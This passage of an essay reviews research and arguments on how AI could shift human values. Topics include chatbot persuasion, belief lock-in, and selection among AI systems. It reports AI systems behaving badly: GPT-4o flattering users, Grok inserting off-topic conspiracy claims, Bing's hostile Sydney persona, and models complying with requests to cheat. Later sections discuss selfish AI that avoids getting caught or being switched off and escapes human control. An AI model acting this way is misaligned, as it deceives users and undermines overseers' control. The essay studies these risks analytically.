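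The AI was also better at getting people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Changing people's opinions may also take different methods from changing their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

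So one conversation can change an opinion a lot for a day and leave a small change a year later. These small changes could still add up if people had such conversations every week.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion during everyday chatbot use, when most people are not looking for an argument. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

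Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation moved them by 21.

The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because even people who encountered the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a long exchange full of evidence.

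People who used the persuasive assistant also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades less once people think it takes a political side, so noticing the bias may make an assistant less persuasive as well as reduce its number of users.

This experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly reshape public opinion by changing a chatbot's instructions. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. If it did build up by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and never faded, it would reach 0.22 in a year. But the experiment tested only one instruction about one policy. A slight leaning on how to treat colleagues, parents or strangers would affect an assistant's answers more often, because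 people ask about such things all the time. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad leaning would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it, since it would alter answers on many topics.

Over longer periods, relying on AI may change people's values more than its arguments do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which 992 people took advice from language models every day for five days. Those whose model had access to their earlier conversations or their survey answers came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to tell whether they would also come to adopt a model's standards.

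### Moral judgements and dishonest requests

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One example was a manager promoting an underperforming relative. For four of the acts, participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. For another four, they talked with one that kept to other subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

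Lenient arguments lowered the average rating from about 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who also heard strict arguments, the average for those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, whether or not anyone has argued with them. The average for the comparison cases could not reveal this, because it combined high and low ratings, and their movements towards the middle would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but with so few people in the study, a larger replication would be more convincing. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish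 the wrongdoer. If they had really come to care less about favouritism, they might have wanted milder punishments too.

AI can also change conduct without persuading anyone. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so that anyone could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them:

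- When they had to write a rule telling the machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50 per cent were.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent asked for full accuracy.

The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave almost the same figures for those who chose to delegate. Participants were randomly assigned a method, so those with the dial presumably disapproved of lying as much as the rest, but the dial let them profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly.

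In a further experiment, people gave their instructions in ordinary language, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. Many human agents refused to cheat even though refusing lost them money, but the machines usually obeyed. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Newer models may behave differently. But a society that relies on clerks and accountants to refuse bad orders could lose that protection by replacing them with AI, even if nobody's values changed.

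Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this result from a game in which a group suffers a shared loss unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. The design of the task and the interface seems to affect behavior more than whether a machine is involved.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

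Some practices depend less on what people believe than on what they expect others to do, as footbinding did on Mackie's account. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people it takes to replace a convention. Players in online groups met in pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a picture of a face. After a group had settled on a name, players working for the researchers kept insisting on another. They generally won the group over when they made up about a quarter of it, but failed when they were fewer.

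Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar game with language models in 2025. The models also settled on shared names without anyone directing them, and a committed minority could overturn the group's choice, though the size of minority required varied a lot between models. Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when a single model, tested alone, had no preference.

The new name won in these games because enough players stuck to it. It was no better than the old one, since any name earned the same reward as long as both players used it. Ease of use can also decide the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which a minority's variant beat the majority's because it suited the way people think. A filter that favors ease would work against practices like the Tukanoans' manioc recipe,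 which is tedious but saves lives.

Artificial agents can act as a committed minority that never tires. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a few bots that always cooperated kept people cooperating who might otherwise have stopped. Bots with other instructions could presumably support worse habits. Activists rarely control a quarter of a population, but a company whose assistant advised a quarter of families could change its advice to all of them in one update. Those families might not follow the advice as stubbornly as Centola's paid players held to their instructions, so they might have less influence than a committed minority of the same size.

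### When models learn from people who learned from models

Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could fix a whole population's beliefs in place. They begin with a mathematical model, in which many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity:

1. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe.
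2. The AI combines these beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁ compared with its own evidence.
3. It tells everyone the result, and each person gives it a weight λ₂.
4. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They count that opinion twice and report it again.

With N − 1 people, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, old opinions fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, their weight grows faster than new measurements can accumulate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. At 1.1, for example, the weight of an early error grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 trips. In a group of 100 people, λ₁ and λ₂ only need to be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen, although people may trust an average less when it comes from a bigger crowd.

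The AI in this model does not try to persuade anyone, and everyone reasons sensibly except for one mistake about where the evidence comes from. But the model is about factual beliefs, which new measurements can in principle correct. There may be no measurement that corrects a belief about how to treat animals, so a group might settle on arbitrary values more easily than on arbitrary factual beliefs.

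Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial agents, all run by a small language model. The agents held opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one end of the range. Because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

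Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. The researchers measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in these conversations. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. Over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. For the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

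A sudden change on the date of a switch is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences do not change overnight. But it does not show that anyone's values changed, because WildChat records what people type, which depends on what they want help with. If a new version is much better at writing school essays, for example, thousands of students might ask it about the same set text on religion. Their messages would become more alike while their beliefs stayed as varied as before. The data also do not show that retraining on human messages caused the drop, and the hypothesis needs that step to form a loop. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and recommend randomised experiments.

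### Whether people are becoming more alike

AI has influenced how people speak. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite research which found that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. They also cite evidence that training models to be helpful and inoffensive narrows the range of concepts they use, and that no model tested matched the diversity of a human population. People can adopt a word without adopting an opinion, though, so the finding about speech doesn't show whether they are copying more than AI's vocabulary.

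Using several different models might preserve some variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but then quickly got worse at predicting the original text. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. The experiment involved no people and measured accuracy at predicting text, so it is only suggestive about culture, but it does show how a uniform system can look better at first and do worse later.

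Surveys cannot yet show whether AI is making countries' values more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found countries' values moving apart, but their survey data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The studies of AI measure diversity among all users together, so WildChat's overall figures cannot show whether people are becoming more alike only within each country or across the whole world, and only convergence across countries would weaken selection between societies.

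### What decides which AI systems spread

Even if AI has had little influence on values so far, it matters what shapes the values that AI systems express. Han and colleagues suggest studying one common training method as cultural selection acting on AI. In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This process meets the same conditions as selection between societies: answers vary, the next version of the model inherits the successful habits, and success depends on the answer's traits. But a generation lasts months instead of 25 years, and an answer succeeds when somebody likes it.

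OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model in 2025 is an example of this kind of selection. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise poor ideas and encourage people's anger and doubts. Three days later OpenAI started to remove the update. It explained in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery. The company had released the update after users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off.

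Users' approval had favoured the flattery, and the company removed it because of public complaints and its own judgement. Neither step depended on how well any society was functioning. Three days of flattery had not made any country poorer or weaker, and a correction that depended on such a decline might have taken decades. The correction was fast because the flattery was obvious. An assistant that merely took its user's side in every quarrel might have survived, because its users would rate it highly and the harm would fall on their colleagues and relatives, who do not get to rate it.

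Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this difference between pleasing the user and suiting the world. In their model some set of values serves people best in current conditions, and conditions keep changing. At each step a person moves a fraction w of the way towards those values, through experience. The person also moves a fraction α towards an AI assistant's picture of what they value, and the assistant updates that picture by a fraction λ. If conditions change at a steady rate, the person ends up behind them by

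(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

With the defaults w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 without the assistant's influence, and it rises to 120 when α is 0.5. But the gap between the person and the assistant is 10 steps in all these cases. People in the model use the assistant as long as it agrees with them, so their use doesn't fall as both drop further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding disagreement. Hiding four fifths of the disagreement keeps use at 78 per cent at a distance that would normally reduce it to 29 per cent.

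The fraction w represents functional pressure here, and the assistant weakens its effect without removing it. Whether this is bad depends on which values the pressure favors. If an automated economy rewarded people for giving up on democracy, an assistant that held them to their old values would slow the loss. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting what society rewards can be morally necessary. The model's settings are assumptions, not estimates from real users, so the model can't be used to predict how large the lag would be in practice.

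Sales also act as a filter, but only on what customers can notice. Velez and colleagues found that people were less inclined to keep using an assistant that seemed biased. False claims are harder to spot. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A company might therefore lose customers if its assistant preaches at them, but not if it misinforms them.

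Developers' policies can override what users want. Köbis and colleagues reduced cheating by adding to the user's instructions an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll. More general reminders about honesty usually worked less well, and the newer models they tested were harder to correct than GPT-4, possibly because their developers had trained them harder to please users. Policies can also introduce a bias that no user asked for. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The bias was noticeable because the claims were off topic, and it would have been much harder to detect if they had appeared only in relevant conversations.

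Courts and regulators can consider harm to people who never use the product. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting algorithm that engaged in unlawful price-fixing, and a writing tool whose maker faced sanctions because the tool invented details for customer reviews. Both mainly harmed third parties, such as tenants and shoppers, whom user ratings leave out. This makes law the filter most likely to respond to how well a society works. But courts and regulators need an identifiable wrong, and it is hard to see who could bring a case over a gradual change in a whole country's values.

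## Arguments about competition and selection once AI does most of the work

Courts may be unable to act against a gradual change in a country's values, but the change could still be limited if it harms people so much that too few remain to sustain it. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit was real and that AI could remove it. Other writers expect competition among AI systems to bring back harsher selection than any modern country faces. Nobody has seen an economy in which AI does most of the work, so both sides rely on models, analogies and the history of societies that needed people.

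### Culture without human followers

The argument that Kulveit and colleagues make about culture runs as follows:

1. Beliefs, practices and values last only if people take them up and pass them on.
2. A culture that badly damaged its followers therefore lost them, or their community lost out to others.
3. AI systems can create, select and spread culture themselves, which printing presses and cameras could not do.
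4. A culture could then keep growing while it ruined the people living under it.

History supports the first two steps only in a weak form. Kulveit and colleagues admit the old limit was far from perfect, but they think harmful customs that last usually bring some benefit. On Mackie's account, however, footbinding lasted for centuries although nearly every family would have been better off if all had stopped. The limit required only that a culture keep enough people alive to carry it on, and many cruel cultures did. So AI would remove a protection against the most extreme cultures, such as one that urged all its followers to starve, but the limit never protected people much against ordinary cruelty.

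Microsoft's Bing chatbot provides a small example of the third step. In early 2023 it sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats this as a miniature case of AI displacing people from the evolution of their own culture. That seems too strong, because people who found Sydney funny or alarming did much of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

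The fourth step depends on money, because a culture that machines carry still needs chips and electricity, and at present people or their firms pay for both. If nobody wanted what an AI system was promoting, its owner would have little reason to keep it running. Machines could sustain a culture that people had abandoned only if the machines controlled their own resources or their owners gained from it.

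Rapid cultural change is a danger even while culture still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took decades to grow wary of email spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Suppose people need ten years to learn to resist a harmful idea. If a new one appears every twenty years, there is one they can't yet resist about half the time, but if a new one appears every two years, there are five at once. AI might also help people see through such ideas sooner, so the danger depends on whether it speeds up the arrival of harmful ideas more than it speeds up learning to resist them.

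Sahoo argues that people may not notice the harm. People know when they have lost a job, but once their values have shifted, they judge the change by the new values. This is a real difficulty, though people can still compare their society with its past or with other countries. Comparing countries would be less useful if the same AI systems had changed them all in the same way.

### Whether an automated economy would still need people

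The economy now needs people both to make things and to buy them. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that the share of GDP paid for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what firms produce.

People could still be comfortable. Suppose consumers spend 70 in an economy of 100 today, and later spend 140 in an economy of 10,000. They would be twice as rich, but their spending would make up only 1.4 per cent of demand. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present state of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence on the states around them. In a worse economic outcome for people, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and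 energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looked rich. The survival limit would no longer protect them, because the economy could grow without them.

People might remain necessary for longer than this suggests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists three roles they could keep: checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it, settling conflicts between values, and acting when nobody knows the odds. It describes each role as precarious. People learn to check expert work by first doing the simpler parts, and if AI takes over those parts, few will gain that experience. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. At that stage the economy would still depend heavily on some workers, but this would not help the people those workers had replaced.

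People could also keep control after they stopped working. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children supply the values, and the guard supplies the labour. AI could similarly do all the work in an economy whose purposes people still chose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would still be able to vote, regulate AI and tax the firms it runs. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on human work, because AIs, unlike people, may not choose leisure over work when taxed.

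Kulveit and colleagues answer that taxing AI to support everyone only moves the problem to the state. People would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them and may have less reason to keep elections. Law and ownership might still protect people, but somebody has to keep choosing to enforce the law, whereas the need for workers put pressure on rulers whatever they believed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, above all organised resistance. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. Fear of becoming unnecessary could lead voters and unions to restrict AI long before it replaced them.

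The charge is not quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, regulation and revolt, and argue that AI would weaken them. But Jedlička is right that we cannot simply assume present trends will continue until nobody can resist. A strike against automation works only while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to act while the threat still looked distant.

### Hanson's case that selection has already failed

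Robin Hanson thinks functional pressure on values broke down well before AI. A cook can test a new recipe alone, but norms and marks of status have to be shared, so people can learn whether they work only by comparing whole communities over generations. His essay *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes* gives the example of an army, which attempts far more small manoeuvres than wars and so learns how to win a skirmish much faster than how to plan a war. Hanson concludes that a society's most basic values should change slowest, because it has the least evidence about them.

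*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* and Hanson's own essays suggest this outline:

1. The most important cultural evolution takes place between cultures, not within them.
2. Cultures have become fewer. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, whose elites now largely share a single world culture.
3. Famine, disease and war rarely destroy a culture any more.
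4. Values nevertheless change faster than before, partly because people admire activists who change them.
5. Values therefore move away from what keeps a society going. The main sign of this is that people have too few children to replace themselves.

Hanson expects falling fertility to shrink the world's population and nearly halt innovation. Before innovation nearly stops, he expects a little more progress than the world would make in 50 years at past rates.

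Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that selection does not constrain, whether or not anyone reflected on it. Britain's campaign against the slave trade might count as drift in his sense, because it was expensive and activists led it. It was not value drift in the sense used here, because people argued about it for decades and chose it. So even if Hanson is right about selection, some of the changes he worries about may be improvements.

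The third step of the outline is the best supported, since conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. The second step is doubtful, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values were moving apart. Hanson could answer that elites have converged while populations have not, a difference that can't be seen in national averages.

Falling fertility is serious evidence about the survival limit, because a population falls by more than 80 per cent in five generations if each generation is a third smaller than the last. Falling fertility is weaker evidence that values in general no longer fit what societies need. Births have fallen in countries with very different values, which looks more like a common response to something than like random drift.

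A reader who commented on *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes* argued that new technology and wealth require new values, because a medieval serf's contempt for book learning would make a person unemployable today. The reader also argued that women in rich countries have fewer children because they have more attractive things to do. On this view, we should expect values to change rapidly when conditions do.

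The reply works for values whose benefits people can see, such as respect for education. It is less able to explain changes with no visible benefit, and it doesn't show that low fertility is sustainable. Each couple may have good reasons to have one child, but a society of such couples will still shrink. The reply does weaken Hanson's inference from speed, because if AI changes how people live within a decade, values that stayed the same could fit the new conditions worse than values that changed.

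### Slow replacement by high-fertility groups

Selection may already be acting on fertility. Hanson has suggested that groups such as the Amish and the Mennonites, Christian communities with large families, could eventually replace the present majority. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* replies that this would be selection working "as intended".

The time a fast-growing group would take to become the majority depends on how many of its children stay. Suppose a group makes up one person in a thousand and doubles every 25 years, while everyone else declines by a third over the same period. If all its children stay, the group becomes the majority in about 160 years. If a fifth of each generation leaves and adopts the majority's habits, it takes more than 200 years. If half leave, the group stops growing and never makes up more than a quarter of the population, because those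 who leave keep adding to the majority.

AI could change how many people leave strict communities. A teenager who can talk privately with an AI system about life elsewhere may be more likely to go. A community could also try to keep its children by running its own system that patiently answered all their doubts. Selection would then favour groups that kept their children away from outside AI, as well as groups that had many children.

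This would restore the survival limit but give little support to the moral filter, because large families and obedience to elders can accompany either kindness or cruelty. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* also objects that Hanson claims to view culture from outside but fears losing things valued by people inside the present culture, such as technology and liberalism. The objection is sound. Someone who thinks liberal values are worth keeping has to defend them as good, because selection favouring another culture is no reason to prefer it.

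### Digital minds under selection

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson extends the argument to digital minds, which could be human-level AI systems or emulations (software copies of human brains). They would solve the problem of a shrinking workforce, and Hanson asks whether they would also solve cultural drift.

Selection would probably become much stronger, because people could copy digital workers faster than the economy could grow. If output doubled every three months while the number of workers doubled every week, after three months there would be about 8,000 times as many workers but only twice the output. In practice, copying would stop once a worker earned only enough to pay for its own computing. At that point a digital culture that wasted resources could die out, as poor farming communities once did.

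Hanson is less sure about the other conditions. Easy communication would make digital cultures more alike, but groups might manage the change to digital life differently, which would create new variety. He sees no reason for digital minds' natural rates of drift to differ much from ours if they inherit our mixture of caution and admiration for reformers. People might also control digital minds so tightly that the minds could not form their own cultures. Hanson thinks this would amount to slavery and would prolong the drift of the whole civilisation, and he considers it a neglected downside of AI safety work.

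This conclusion depends on treating selection as a benefit in itself. A world of digital workers earning just enough to keep running would select strongly for performance, but it might be a terrible place if those workers could suffer. It would not protect human values either, because selection would act on the cultures of digital minds. Human culture would benefit only if the minds in the successful cultures happened to care about people.

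### Whether competition would favour cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that renewed competition might be less harsh than many writers fear. They worry that if AI systems multiply until resources barely support them, every value that does not help them multiply will disappear. Millidge points out that plankton have lived under such conditions for a very long time without one kind replacing all the others. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Each species also has limited energy and cannot be good at everything.

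The same kind of competition produced human beings. Affection helps animals rely on each other, curiosity helps them learn, and anger at cheats discourages cheating. Millidge thinks cultures later built ideals such as justice and liberalism on these feelings because these ideals let larger groups work together. AI systems that had to live with one another might develop similar values for the same reasons.

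Diversity and cooperation need separate arguments, though, because competition can preserve variety, as it does among plankton, without leading to cooperation. Millidge lists several conditions for cooperation, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and the ability to remember who cheated.

Changing the prisoner's dilemma from Ao and Wu's model, in which moral AI made cooperative people rarer, shows why equal power matters. Each side gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a side that cheats a cooperator gets 5. Suppose two AI systems meet repeatedly and each cooperates until the other cheats. If the chance of another round is always above one half, both do better by cooperating. But if one is strong enough to seize 4 points in every round after it cheats, it does better by cheating, however long they go on meeting.

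People would be the weaker party in most dealings with advanced AI. AI systems might keep their promises to one another but treat people the way people treat chickens, which also can't retaliate. As partial solutions, Millidge suggests making as many AI systems as possible care about people, so that they band together against those that don't, and connecting human brains more directly to AI. The first would work if the AI systems that care about people stay strong enough to counter the others, which depends on whether caring about people puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

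Millidge also describes conditions under which AI systems would not need values like ours. If they could read each other's code, they might be unable to cheat and have no use for a sense of honour. If they could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, they would not need a rule against it. Human morality may be partly a shortcut that people use because they cannot read each other's minds or work out every consequence.

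### Copying the winner's strategy

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith points out that some competition harms everyone who takes part. In an arms race, each side would prefer that all of them spent less, so they have a reason to agree on limits. Carlsmith thinks better technology might make such agreements easier. They would not work with what Carlsmith calls a locust, an agent that cares only about growing and consuming resources, because it has nothing to gain from a truce.

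The usual reassurance is the strategy-stealing argument, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that an AI with alien values controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI does, so people should keep 99 per cent.

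This argument assumes that good plans for gaining power are useful whatever one wants the power for. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paper clips and an AI that wants people to flourish can build the same factories and defences, and differ only in what they do once the contest is over. If that is right, competition selects for patience and skill but not for particular ultimate values.

The reply fails when a group cannot postpone acting on its good values. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything, and its resources grow by 10 per cent a year. The other spends part of its gains on feeding and housing people, so its resources grow by 9 per cent. The second group could grow as fast as the first by postponing this spending, but the people would starve. If it keeps spending, it holds about 29 per cent of the total resources after 100 years and about 1 per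 cent after 500 years.

Carlsmith mentions several other handicaps:

- An agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing.
- An agent that stops to reflect may arrive too late.
- An agent that does not care what its successors value can create them without checking them.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.

Readers of Christiano's post also suggested that an AI that helps people with whatever they want at the moment may be unable to copy the plans of an AI with a long-term aim, because it has no such aim of its own. They added that its users may not understand those plans well enough to ask for them.

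These arguments don't prove that locusts would win. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to choose the most dangerous rival imaginable, since such an agent may never appear. Much also depends on whether an attacker can take what others already hold. If defence is easy, a group that grows at 9 per cent will have a shrinking share but can keep what it has and look after its people. One reader of the talk put the probability that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Nobody has tested this, and on Earth the advantage has shifted between attack and defence with each generation of weapons.

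A world of locusts might also contain some things of value. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. Carlsmith leaves the question open but thinks the danger is serious enough that the best futures would probably require limits on competition.

### Hendrycks's selection argument and the comparison with breeding

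Agents that put their own growth first could arise without anyone designing them. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection would produce selfish AI. AI systems meet the conditions for selection because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and people use some far more than others.

Hendrycks expects successful AIs to have unpleasant traits. An AI with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught". If a firm has come to rely on one AI and can easily switch off another, the one it relies on is more likely to survive. Firms that insist on checking every decision will lose business to those that don't.

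Selection among AI systems could be very fast. A value with a 10 per cent advantage per generation takes about 2,400 years, or 96 generations, to spread through human societies. If a new generation of AI systems appeared every month, 96 generations would take eight years.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting these conditions is not enough to produce selfishness. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. In the wild nobody does, so the traits that persist are those that help their carriers survive. Companies, customers and regulators select AI systems for reasons of their own, and can plan changes as well as choose among random ones. They therefore think that AI development resembles domestication more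 than evolution in the wild.

They add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they do not want to die in a crash. But a firm whose AI deceives its competitors, or a user whose assistant always takes her side, may be satisfied with the product. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people also breed dogs to fight and armies will want lethal AI.

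AI developers, like breeders, also select only for traits they can see. Thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter users in 2025, which OpenAI had not intended. Farmers who knew nothing of genes sometimes bred poisonous potatoes by accident, and Boudry and Friederich accept that developers understand the inner workings of AI systems about as poorly as those farmers understood genes. They reply that this ignorance does not in itself favour selfishness. But it does mean that developers can fail to notice a trait that helps an AI stay in use.

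Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, so the two sides disagree partly about how long people will keep deciding which systems get copied. When they wrote, GPT-4 was not producing its own successor. The comparison with dogs, which people breed, applies less as AI takes over more of that work. Boudry and Friederich expect a highly intelligent AI to plan its own evolution, which would also make selection less blind. The result would then depend on the AI's values when it started planning, and human breeders would no longer influence it.

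### Values that no rival can challenge

Ending competition is the surest way to stop it from eroding good values. One power might become too dominant to challenge, or the major powers might agree to limit competition and use AI to enforce the agreement. Either outcome could protect things that a growth race would destroy, such as care for people who produce nothing, but it could also protect bad values that competition would have removed.

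In Japan, an old order that privileged the samurai did not long survive the arrival of American warships. A world government with an equally outdated order would face no foreign rivals. It could make everyone slightly poorer each year, and its citizens would have no richer neighbour to copy or move to. The performance filter would no longer work at all, leaving only the survival limit. If machines grew the food and did the policing, even a government that let its population dwindle could carry on.

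In the past, large states eventually fell, partly because their rulers had to rely on other people. In Millidge's example, a pharaoh who wants to conquer new land must send a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Hanson thinks farming-era empires typically rose and fell over about 300 years, often falling because their norms decayed from within. AI could slow this decay by teaching every generation the same norms and watching for officials who ignored them.

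Small changes in stability make a large difference over time. A government with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI reduced that risk to 0.01 per cent, the government would have an even chance of lasting almost 7,000 years. Lock-in could also happen without a government or anyone planning it, because the feedback loop described in the Lock-in Hypothesis could fix a population's beliefs in place.

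A dominant power might still change from within. Its departments and AI systems would compete for influence, and those best at gaining it might not share the founders' values. Distance could also weaken its control. Millidge points out that a mind spread between stars would wait years for each exchange of messages, so it would have to trust distant successors to keep its values. But selection inside a single power might favour those who please its leaders, which is a different skill from running a society well.

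A narrower agreement might carry less risk. States could ban AI systems that seek only to grow, much as they ban slavery or child labour, and otherwise go on competing. But someone would have to detect violations, and a body able to inspect every large computer in the world would be close to a world government. Carlsmith, who favours some limits, worries that even a well-intentioned attempt could end in tyranny or stagnation.

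The agreement could also expire after a fixed time, so that each generation would have to renew it. This would help if people could still judge it independently. After fifty years, though, most voters would have grown up with AI systems that followed the agreement's rules, and they might renew it without seriously considering alternatives.
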